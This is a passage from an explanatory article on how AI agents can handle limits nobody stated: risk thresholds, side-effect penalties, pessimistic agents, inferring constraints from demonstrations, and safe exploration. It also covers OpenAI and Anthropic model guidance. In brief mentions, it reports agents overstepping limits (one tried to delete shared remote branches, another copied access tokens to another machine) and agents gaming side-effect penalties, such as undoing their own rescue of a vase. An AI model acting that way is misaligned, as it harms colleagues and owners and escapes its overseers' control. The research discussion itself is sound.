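Different numbers, such as looser or tighter limits, would change the order of the rows but not how each rule can go wrong. A chance constraint ignores severity, as the strict rule does, and gives a robot that has already broken one limit no reason to respect the next. An expected-cost limit treats a 1% chance of a violation costing 100 as no worse than a certain violation costing 1, so a plan may meet the limit while carrying a small risk of disaster. The worst-case rule depends on what the agent includes in $\mathcal{C}$, which matters a great deal when there are many unknown features.

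### Small risks add up

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being forbidden. The chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If the agent can accept at most a 5% chance of a violation, it can take only five such actions. For it to take all 100 within that limit, each action's risk would have to be about 0.05%.

If an agent takes 100 actions that each have a 1% chance of being forbidden, the chance that at least one is forbidden can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the risks are related. It is 1% if the same doubt lies behind every action, such as a 1% chance that the owner wanted nothing touched at all. Similarly, crossing the same carpet 100 times is no riskier than crossing it once, because the owner either minds or doesn't. But if the owner has locked exactly one of 100 features and the agent has no idea which,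 changing all 100 is certain to violate the constraint.

The worst-case rule handles this badly because a small change in how the designer defines "plausible" can take the agent from being free to change everything to being free to change nothing. With 100 independent features, each locked with probability 1%, the set with nothing locked has a probability of 37%, and each set with exactly one locked feature has a probability of only 0.37%. If a set needs a probability of at least 1% to count as plausible, only the set with nothing locked qualifies, and the agent may change all 100 features, with a 63% risk that at least one is locked. If the agent instead keeps the most probable sets until they add up to 95%, it has to include every set with one locked feature. Together those sets cover all 100 features, so the agent may change nothing.

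### Jackson and Smith's objection

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that risk thresholds create a problem for anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. The absolutist holds that it is permissible to shoot him if he means to kill them, but never if he is innocent, however many lives it would save. Since nobody can be certain of his intentions, the absolutist needs a threshold, and may shoot only if the probability that he is innocent is low enough. If a second skier on another slope threatens another ten people, the probability of innocence may be just under the threshold for each skier, while the probability that at least one of them is innocent is over it. The absolutist may then shoot either skier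 alone, but not both.

If a robot tolerates a risk of up to 5%, it can do either of two errands that each carry an independent 4% risk, but not both, because their combined risk is 7.84%.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that constraints protect people individually. On their view, the absolutist should ask whether the risk to each skier is acceptable and has no reason to add the two risks. This view fits a robot that runs errands for two different owners, each of whom faces a 4% risk, but it doesn't help much when both carpets belong to the same person. It also lets the expected number of violations grow without limit as the agent serves more people, which is a serious problem for a developer with millions of users.

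Another reply applies the tolerance to the whole plan, so the robot does the more valuable errand and skips the other. This is consistent as long as somebody defines where a plan begins and ends. If the plan is everything the robot will ever do, the robot eventually uses up its tolerance and must follow the strict rule again. If the plan is a single errand, the robot can meet any tolerance by splitting its work into enough errands, or by handing parts of it to other agents with tolerances of their own. A designer can stipulate a day or a task as the unit, which may be good enough for engineering, but it would not satisfy Jackson and Smith, who want to know what makes an act right.

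The objection doesn't apply to the strict rule, since two plans that each carry no risk also carry none together. But the robot can treat a plan's risk as zero only by assuming that its list of free features contains no errors. If each entry has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the sums above apply to the strict robot as well.

### Penalising change in general

An agent can also be cautious without any beliefs about what is forbidden if its objective includes a penalty for how much it changes its environment. The hope is that most things people would forbid are large or irreversible changes, so avoiding those would avoid most violations.

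Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measure change by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let $R(s; z)$ be a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent can get from state $s$ to state $z$. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{z \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; z) - R(s_t; z),\, 0\big)$$

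The agent multiplies this by a weight and subtracts the result from its reward. Suppose the weight is 20, each state counts as either reachable or unreachable, and the robot can close doors and push boxes back but cannot clean a carpet. Crossing the carpet makes every state with a clean carpet unreachable. Those are half of all states, so the penalty is 10 and the carpet route is worth −12. Moving boxes and opening doors adds no penalty because the robot can undo both, so it takes the route past b1, which is worth −5.

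Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure change by how well the agent could pursue other goals. They give it $n$ auxiliary reward functions and write $Q_i(s,a)$ for the value it could get on the $i$-th one after taking action $a$. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent then maximises

$$r(s,a) - \frac{k}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\, Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \,\big|$$

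where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step and $k$ is the weight. Turner and colleagues found that this produced careful behaviour in small grid worlds even when they generated the auxiliary goals at random, so the designer does not have to guess what people care about. Because of the absolute value, the agent also pays for gaining abilities. That discourages it from gathering resources it does not need, but it charges the robot for finding a useful key as well.

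The choice of baseline causes several of the known failures. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. Given a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, it collects the reward and puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes both incentives. But then the robot that opens a door is penalized at most once, when it opens the door, and has no reason to close it before the cat gets out.

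The penalty can also fail whatever the baseline. If box b1 contains something fragile and the robot's model has no feature for the contents, the penalty is zero even when a push breaks them. Some forbidden acts change almost nothing, such as reading someone's private letters, which leaves every state as reachable as before. The penalty would probably have discouraged the agent that tried to delete the remote branches, since nobody could restore them, but it would have done little to stop the model that copied access tokens to another machine. As with other penalties, a big enough reward outweighs this one.

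### Pessimism about untested hypotheses

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), study an agent that applies worst-case reasoning to its whole model of the world. The agent has a list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives out rewards, each with a probability that it updates as evidence comes in. At each step it takes the most probable hypotheses until their total probability passes a threshold, and then chooses the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable of them:

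$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of hypotheses it kept.

This produces caution about things nobody thought of because some hypotheses cannot be ruled out until the harm occurs. For example, one hypothesis might match the true one except that all reward stops permanently once somebody drives into lava. Until somebody does, both make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. If the lava hypothesis began 1000 times less probable than the truth, it is still 1000 times less probable after a million uneventful days. An agent with a threshold a little above 99.9% therefore keeps that hypothesis in its set and stays out of the lava, even if its designers did not know lava existed.

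Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not itself cause an event that has never happened before. They assume that the agent has unlimited computing power and that its list of hypotheses includes the true one, along with versions that match it until the new event happens and then predict the lowest possible reward. Such a pessimistic agent would hardly explore on its own, so it can hand control to a mentor, such as a human. It defers to the mentor less and less over time, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

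The guarantee covers unprecedented actions, whether or not they are forbidden, so the agent avoids a harmless new action as firmly as a harmful one. But if the mentor once deleted an old remote branch for good reason, deleting remote branches has a precedent, and the guarantee no longer covers it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, aim at a check that can veto single actions. It should put an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm, although nobody knows which hypothesis is true. Their argument for evidence that arrives in any order rests on a fact about Bayesian updating: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the probability of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta$ times its starting value. So the check can keep every hypothesis above that floor and use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives:

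$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \theta^{*}) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \mathcal{M}_t} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \theta)$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ is the true hypothesis, $a$ is the action, and $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the set of hypotheses whose probability is above the floor at time $t$. If the true hypothesis started with a probability of 1 in 1000 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the floor is 1 in 20,000.

With so low a floor, many improbable hypotheses survive, and the most alarming one sets the bound. The effect is extreme when the uncertainty is about limits, because any given set of limits either forbids opening d2 or allows it. The bound is therefore 1 as soon as a single surviving hypothesis has d2 locked. The check would then stop the robot from opening a door that is 99% likely to be free, which in practice is the strict rule. The method does better with physical risks, where hypotheses give intermediate probabilities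 and evidence arrives without anyone having to be asked, whereas the robot gets no evidence about d2 from an owner who says nothing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Neither company adopts the strict rule in the documents it publishes on how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects an agent with incomplete instructions to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the current version, dated 29 October 2026, OpenAI asks models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

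An update to OpenAI's Model Spec made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that it had been a root-level principle, which only OpenAI sets. Users can now explicitly override it. thezvi regrets the change but also passes on the view that it makes little practical difference. The change makes sense for limits that protect only the user, who can waive them, but less sense for something like a shared branch, where the side effect falls on colleagues who were never consulted. A separate root-level rule tells the model to treat side effects as real unless it has explicit instructions otherwise, even if the task looks like a test or a simulation.

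The Model Spec is stricter once the user and the model have agreed on limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes several of its examples. Before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a period of 24 hours, and it may not exceed either, even when doing so would serve the user. A model with permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking must still stop if the supplier's bank details change, because the permission rested on an assumption that no longer holds. In a third case, a user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. thezvi reports that the new text also forbids getting round a restriction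 through delegation, which closes one of the loopholes in per-task risk budgets.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, says that caution has drawbacks and that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". Its list of a model's possible faults includes refusing reasonable requests because of very unlikely harms and checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks. A model should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and it should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If asked to fix one bug, for example, it should point out others it notices but not necessarily fix them. But it should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to.

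So the default depends on what is at stake. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but thinks rules make most sense where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. Varying the default with the stakes avoids needless detours and takes account of severity, which the strict rule ignores. But the model must notice that an action is severe or irreversible before taking it, and the agent that went to delete the remote branches did not. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October text, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

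## What can the agent infer from how people behave?

If an owner walks around the carpet every day, a robot watching her can learn that the carpet may be off limits, even if she has never mentioned it. Constraint inference means working out the limits a person was following from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the person doing a task. If a shorter route was open and nobody took it, that route may have been forbidden. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Malik and colleagues, illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but a lion occupies it, so the expert takes the longer route. A learner that knew only the reward scheme would cross the lower bridge, but one that notices the expert's detour can conclude that the bridge is off limits without finding out about the lion.

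### What ten trips show

Suppose a person would take a certain route on 40% of trips if it were allowed. A robot watches ten trips and never sees the person take it. The chance of this is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, if the route is allowed, and 100% if it is forbidden. The robot's observation is therefore about 165 times as likely if the route is forbidden.

The probability that the route is allowed depends on what the robot believed beforehand as well as on the 0.6%. A robot that gave the ban a 30% chance before watching should now give it 98.6%, while one that started at 1% should only go up to 63%. Unpopular routes provide much weaker evidence. If people would take a route on 5% of trips when it is allowed, there is a 60% chance that they won't take it on any of ten trips, and the robot would have to watch 90 trips to bring that down to 1%. The calculation also assumes that each trip is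 a separate decision. If someone chose a route years ago and follows it out of habit, all their recorded trips reflect a single decision.

The 40% has to come from somewhere. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get such figures from a model of a person who usually, but not always, picks a good route. The learner already knows the reward $R(\xi)$ of each path $\xi$ and lacks only the limits. If $C$ is a set of limits, a path that respects them has probability

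$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

and any other path has probability zero. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all the permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ describes how reliable the person is. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she always takes the best path.

A limit that rules out popular paths makes $Z(C)$ smaller, so it raises the probability of every path that remains. The limits that best explain the demonstrations are therefore those that rule out the most probability without ruling out anything the person did:

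$$C^{*} = \arg\max_{C} \; P(\Xi_C^-) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D} \cap \Xi_C^- = \emptyset$$

Here $\Xi_C^-$ is the set of paths that $C$ forbids, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, and $P$ is the probability of a path before adding $C$.

In the building with the switch, suppose the owner makes the trip herself ten times and always goes past box b2. If her preferences match the route values used earlier and $\beta$ is 0.5, the model gives these probabilities:

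| Route | No limits | Carpet locked | Carpet and b1 locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | 70.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Past box b1 | 15.6% | 52.3% | 0 |
| Past box b2 | 9.5% | 31.7% | 66.5% |
| Around the boxes | 3.5% | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| Long detour | 1.3% | 4.3% | 9.0% |

Scobee and Sastry's learner adds one limit at a time. It cannot lock box b2 or door d2, because the owner changed both. Locking the carpet rules out 70.1% of the probability and locking b1 rules out 15.6%, so the learner locks the carpet first and recalculates. This strengthens the evidence for locking b1. If b1 were not locked, the owner would have had an 18% chance of avoiding the b1 route on all ten trips while the carpet was still an option, but only about a 0.06% chance with the carpet locked. The learner then locks b1 too and stops, because the remaining routes change only things the owner changed herself.

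In larger problems the learner stops adding limits when another would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. Adding limits one at a time may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that it always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best combination of the same size. They also consider only limits that ban a single state, action or feature. Without some restriction, the best explanation of ten trips past b2 would be that everything the owner did not do is forbidden.

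On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found limits on a feature, an action and some states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the bottom right corner would make that move anyway. In a test with real people, the method first used walks across an empty room to learn how people choose a path. It then detected an obstacle on the floor from recordings of 16 volunteers walking round it, though it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three clear ones. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, many of the limits it inferred on the grid were false.

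Also, the method can learn a limit only if every demonstration respects it. If the owner runs across the carpet once to catch a falling lamp, the learner can no longer conclude that the carpet is off-limits, even if she has walked around it hundreds of times.

### Treating every cheaper route as forbidden

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, learn more from each demonstration by assuming more about the demonstrator. They assume that she takes the best permitted path, or comes within a known margin of it, and that the learner knows what she is trying to minimize and how she can move. Any better path that she could have taken must then break a limit. In the building, one trip past b2 would be enough to show that b1 is locked, because the route past b1 is a minute shorter and changes only b1 and d2, and she opened d2 herself.

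A more efficient path than the demonstrated one usually passes through many places, and the learner cannot tell which of them is forbidden. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and write the evidence as an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which each cell is either 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). The cells on a demonstrated path must add up to 0, and the cells on each more efficient untaken path must add up to at least 1. It is hard to locate one unsafe cell on a long path, so they generate alternatives that differ from the demonstration at only one point, which must then be unsafe.

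A 5-by-5 grid has $2^{25}$ possible forbidden areas, or about 34 million. In one such grid, where the actual forbidden area was U-shaped, four demonstrations left 256 possibilities consistent with the cells that the demonstrators had crossed. Also considering the more efficient paths that the demonstrators had not taken left three. More demonstrations could not have separated those three, because no task in the grid had a more efficient path through just one of the doubtful cells.

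Chou and colleagues also prove that a learner can be certain only about the part of a forbidden area within one step of its edge. Any path that goes deeper also crosses the edge, so the demonstrator's avoidance of that path doesn't show that the interior is forbidden too. This doesn't matter for an agent that moves like the demonstrator, because it can't reach the interior without crossing the edge, but an agent that takes longer steps could jump over the edge.

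People do not act optimally. When Chou and colleagues recorded people steering a simulated car around an obstacle, they treated a path as certainly unsafe only if it was more than 10% better, by the task's objective, than the one the person drove. They gave paths that were better by a smaller margin a probability of being unsafe. The error was higher than in their other experiments.

All of these methods need a list of states, features or cells, which is impractical for a robot with many joints. Malik and colleagues start from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood but replace the list with a neural network that gives every state and action a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be allowed. The score of a path is the product of the scores of its steps. Training alternates between finding a policy that earns as much reward as it can under the current scores and lowering the scores of steps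 that the policy takes but the demonstrators did not. This scales to continuous movement but gives up the guarantees. The policy also has to practise between updates, when it may break the limits being learned.

### Limits that never got in the way

People's behavior reveals where a limit is only if they had a reason to cross it. Box b3 and door d3 are nowhere near the switch, so a thousand trips to the switch would teach the robot nothing about them. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, show what a learner needs to recover limits exactly in a simple class of control problems. It must know how many limits there are and when the demonstrator was at each one, and it needs enough of those moments to determine every coefficient. Papadimitriou and Li call these assumptions strong.

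The deletion of remote branches that Anthropic described is probably a case of this kind. Suppose a coding agent had studied a year of records in which programmers deleted old branches on their own machines but never on the shared server. These records may not be evidence of a rule against deleting shared branches. Old branches on a server don't clutter anyone's machine, so the programmers may never have wanted to delete them, in which case the records would look the same with or without a rule.

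People may avoid something because they dislike it, even if it is not forbidden. The owner might walk round the carpet because it is cold underfoot, and would not mind if a robot crossed it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that various combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods get round this by assuming that the learner knows the reward. The learner will then mistake any dislike missing from that reward, such as a dislike of cold feet, for a constraint.

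Watching people with different aims helps, because if ten people on ten different errands all walk round the carpet, dislike is a less likely explanation. The multi-task approach in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) looks for a single constraint that accounts for expert behavior across several tasks, each with its own known reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) does not assume that everyone wants the same thing. It sorts the demonstrations into groups, learns separate reward weights for each group, and treats what the groups have in common as the constraint.

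Experts may all avoid some states that are not themselves forbidden. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) makes this point in its title. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the agent can no longer avoid a forbidden one. For example, a careful driver is never two metres from a wall and driving towards it at 100 km/h, because a crash would be unavoidable, even though only the crash itself is forbidden. The set depends on how well the vehicle brakes, so a limit learned from a light car would be too lax for a heavy lorry.

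Demonstrations also show what people allow themselves to do, which may differ from what they allow a machine to do. An owner opens her own letters and a programmer deletes her own branches, but they may not want an agent to do the same. None of the methods here can represent that difference, and for an office assistant it could matter more than anything else in this section.

### Learning what is safe from what people did

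Lindner and colleagues, who proved that reward learning cannot guarantee safety, also developed CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning). The algorithm uses only what people did, so it requires no guesses about why they left something alone and no knowledge of what they wanted.

It describes each policy by its feature expectations, $f(\pi)$, a list of how much of each feature the policy produces on average, with later amounts discounted. It assumes that every limit is linear, meaning that it caps a weighted sum of those amounts: $w_j \cdot f(\pi) \le \xi_j$, where neither the weights $w_j$ nor the cap $\xi_j$ is known. The demonstrators $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ may have quite different goals, but they all respect the same limits. Now take any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are not negative and add up to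 one. For every limit $j$,

$$w_j \cdot f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i \, w_j \cdot f(\pi_i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i \, \xi_j = \xi_j$$

A policy that averages the demonstrations respects every limit that the demonstrators respected, even though nobody knows what the limits are. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are points on a chart, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.

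For example, suppose three people clean the same flat. One vacuums for 30 minutes in the evening and stays out of the baby's room. Another spends 20 minutes in the baby's room and does no evening vacuuming. The third does neither. A robot that vacuums for 15 minutes and spends 10 in the baby's room is safe because its plan is halfway between the first two people's. If it vacuums for 20 minutes and spends 10 in the room, it is outside the hull. That would be fine if the parents had separate limits of 30 and 20 minutes, but it could break a limit on total disturbance that all three people respected. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every policy outside the hull, some set of limits fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. The hull is therefore the largest set of policies that can be called safe on this evidence.

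The algorithm converts the hull's sides into cost functions with thresholds, which gives an ordinary constrained MDP that standard methods can solve for any new reward. If no demonstrator touched a feature, its amount is zero everywhere in the hull, so the robot won't touch it either. For outright bans, CoCoRL therefore comes close to the strict rule of treating unknown features as locked, except that it learns from the demonstrations which features are free. If the demonstrators avoided a feature only because they disliked it, treating it as forbidden makes the robot slower but no less safe.

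The hull grows as people with different goals add demonstrations. Someone who pursues a goal as well as the limits allow ends up at a corner of the true safe set, so with enough variety the robot eventually sees every corner that matters and loses nothing by its caution. But for a safe set with 100 corners, the proven bound requires about 15,200 demonstrations to bring the chance of any loss down to 5%, and the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features.

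In practice, CoCoRL needed fewer demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues first tested it on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times, using 100 random seeds. CoCoRL always returned safe policies and approached the best safe score as demonstrations accumulated, while none of the three reward-learning methods they compared it with learned safe policies. An idealised imitator, which picked the best of the demonstrated policies, did exactly as well as CoCoRL until the researchers changed how the environment responded to actions, and then the imitator became unsafe.

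Another experiment simulated a car at a four-way junction. The algorithm learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on, or learned among defensive drivers and then faced aggressive ones. With about 200 demonstrations, it scored well, and every solution it found inside the hull was safe. Sometimes the optimiser found no solution there, so the car waited at the junction and scored zero. The reward-learning car usually avoided crashes, since these also reduced its reward, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with its goal.

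The demonstrations in both experiments were synthetic. The guarantee holds only if every demonstrator is safe and someone has listed the right features, and Lindner and colleagues name these two requirements as the main limitations. The agent cannot take account of a feature missing from the list, and the vacuum cleaner in Florida had the same problem.

### How sure is the robot?

A robot that follows a chance constraint needs a probability for each limit, which it can estimate from demonstrations. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible constraint and update it after each demonstration, as in the calculation that raised the probability that a route was forbidden from 30% to 98.6%. Exact calculation is infeasible for neural-network constraints, so researchers approximate the result.

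Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier methods discard most of this by using the average constraint. The average may well be looser than the true constraint, and it doesn't become stricter when there is less data. Their method lets the user choose a confidence level, say 90%, and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

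The method estimates what fraction of people would judge a behaviour safe, and represents its uncertainty about this fraction with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion. If nine comparisons suggest that a manoeuvre is safe and one suggests that it is not, the average estimate is 0.83. But at 90% confidence the method uses the value that the true fraction has a 90% probability of exceeding, which is about 0.69. With 90 comparisons in favour and 10 against, that value rises to about 0.85, so more evidence in the same proportion permits more behaviour. In the actual system, a neural network produces the counts by comparing the manoeuvre with each expert demonstration, so the confidence is only as good as the network's measure of similarity.

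Users can apply the same idea to decide when to collect more data. If the constraint at the chosen confidence is so strict that the best policy under it scores below what the user needs, Subramanian and colleagues' algorithm reports that it has too few demonstrations. This is more useful than a single best guess, because the user can record more demonstrations or knowingly accept a lower confidence level. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) has the learner choose which demonstrations would be most informative, and tests this on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm.

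### Learning without unsafe examples

Neural-network methods usually need examples of behaviour outside the demonstrations, which they get by letting the agent practise or by using recordings in which somebody broke the limits. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses simulated examples instead. Its method, CF-KKT, learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, then predicts what would have happened if the controls in part of a demonstration had been slightly different. If the predicted path earns a higher total reward than the original, the method labels it as probably forbidden, because the demonstrator did not take it.

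The method also uses the demonstrations themselves. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions in its name describe the best solution to a constrained problem. If a small change to that solution would still raise the reward, some constraint must be blocking the change. The learned constraint therefore has to rule out every such change.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden area that CF-KKT inferred overlapped with the true one by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.425 for the main earlier method. On five simulated walking and running robots, it cut the time steps spent in violation by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with the earlier method, even though that method had five times as much data, some of it from policies that could break the limits. An ant-like robot's violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per 1000, and its reward fell by about a tenth.

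These are large improvements, but none of the five robots reached zero. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove that an imagined path with a higher return than the demonstrator's must break a limit, but the proof assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator and exact predictions, and they do not expect either in practice. In a test where the limit was a single wall, one trajectory was enough to place it at −2.98, and the true position was −3.0. For another robot, whose demonstrations were further from optimal, the estimate was −2.05, which was too cautious because the true limit allowed the robot to go further.

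Results are less favourable with demonstrations by real people. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded 40 keyboard-driven demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, all without violations. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, practises in the simulator and keeps the estimated value low for situations that look unlike the demonstrations, without inferring a constraint.

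| Task | Safety cost, no constraint | Safety cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 49 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press the right buttons | 299 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object to a target | 245 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

The people's safety cost was zero on every task. SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92%, but on three of the four tasks it earned less than half as much as the people did. The older methods that infer a constraint were inconsistent. One reduced the cost by 98% on the circling task but scored 63 on the first task, worse than the agents with no constraint. Although the hidden limits in these simulations are simple shapes on a floor, none of the algorithms matched the people after learning from 40 of their careful demonstrations.

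### Would learning a penalty do as well?

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth question whether constraint inference needs specialized algorithms. Methods like that of Malik and colleagues solve three nested problems. The outermost searches for the constraint, the middle one finds the right multiplier for it (the penalty per unit of cost), and the innermost finds the best policy at that penalty. If the learner can scale any cost function freely, the middle problem is redundant, because a cost $c$ with a multiplier of 5 is the same as the cost $5c$ with a multiplier of 1. Removing it leaves ordinary reward learning, in which the learner keeps the known reward and infers a penalty to subtract from it.

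This equivalence covers a broad class of constraint functions. According to *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a summary on Hugessen's website, the simpler method matched or outperformed the nested ones on simulated robots. The result suggests that part of the apparent advantage of constraint inference on standard tests came from comparing complicated methods with each other. It does not contradict Lindner and colleagues' counterexample, which depends on cases where every optimal policy within the limits is random.

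Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a reply in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which compares the two approaches mathematically. They confirm that learning a correction to the reward takes fewer samples. However, an inferred constraint transfers better to a new environment, where the reward correction may no longer keep the agent safe. The carpet penalty of 20 failed in the same way when the detour grew from ten minutes to 1000.

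The better method therefore depends on whether the agent will face the same task again. For a factory arm that repeats one movement, Hugessen and colleagues' shortcut is probably the sensible choice. A household robot or a coding agent gets a different task with almost every request, and the gain from breaking a limit changes each time.

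## Can the agent learn the limits by careful trial?

Demonstrations provide little information about places where people had no reason to go. An agent could explore those places itself, as long as it can avoid doing anything forbidden along the way. In safe exploration, the agent starts in states it knows are safe, takes measurements there, and moves to a new state only when the measurements make it very likely to be safe.

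### How SafeMDP moves outward

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm called SafeMDP. Each state $s$ has a safety signal $r(s)$, a number the agent can measure, with some noise, when it is in that state. A state is safe if its signal is at least a threshold $h$. For a vehicle on rough ground, the signal might be the difference between the steepest slope the vehicle can climb and the slope it is on. The agent doesn't know the signal in advance, but it knows which state each action leads to.

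To predict the signal in places it has not visited, the agent uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. This gives every state a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. Each measurement moves the mean and shrinks the standard deviation, both at the measured state and, to a lesser extent, at states near it. The agent then forms a confidence interval for each state:

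$$\mu_{t-1}(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(s)$$

where $t$ counts the measurements and a larger $\beta_t$ makes the agent more cautious. Write $l_t(s)$ for the lowest value that the intervals so far allow. A state counts as safe if some state $s'$ in the previous safe set $\hat{S}_{t-1}$ satisfies

$$l_t(s') - L\, d(s, s') \ge h$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two states and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the signal can change with distance. Suppose the threshold is 0 and $L$ is 2 per metre. If the lowest plausible value at the robot's position is 4, every state within two metres is safe. If the robot goes to the edge of that circle and finds a lowest plausible value of 2 there, it can extend the safe set by another metre in that direction.

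An agent can get stuck in a safe state, such as the floor of a crater with steep walls. SafeMDP therefore adds a state only if the agent can reach it from the previous safe set and return through safe states. Among the states where a favourable reading would enlarge the safe set, the agent goes to the one with the widest interval, measures the signal and recalculates.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements it finds the whole region that can be explored safely, up to a chosen accuracy. The safety guarantee is a chance constraint on the entire exploration, with tolerance $\delta$. The proof assumes that the agent starts in states it knows to be safe, that its moves have predictable results, and that the signal is at least as smooth as the agent believes.

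### Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on terrain data from a 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars. The simulated rover could fail on slopes above 30 degrees, so they set the slope limit at 25. It started on fairly flat ground, near a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. In 525 rounds it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe move. Without the return requirement, the rover soon got stuck. Without the slope limit, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually tried an unsafe move. A third version kept both rules but did not look for states that would enlarge the safe set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

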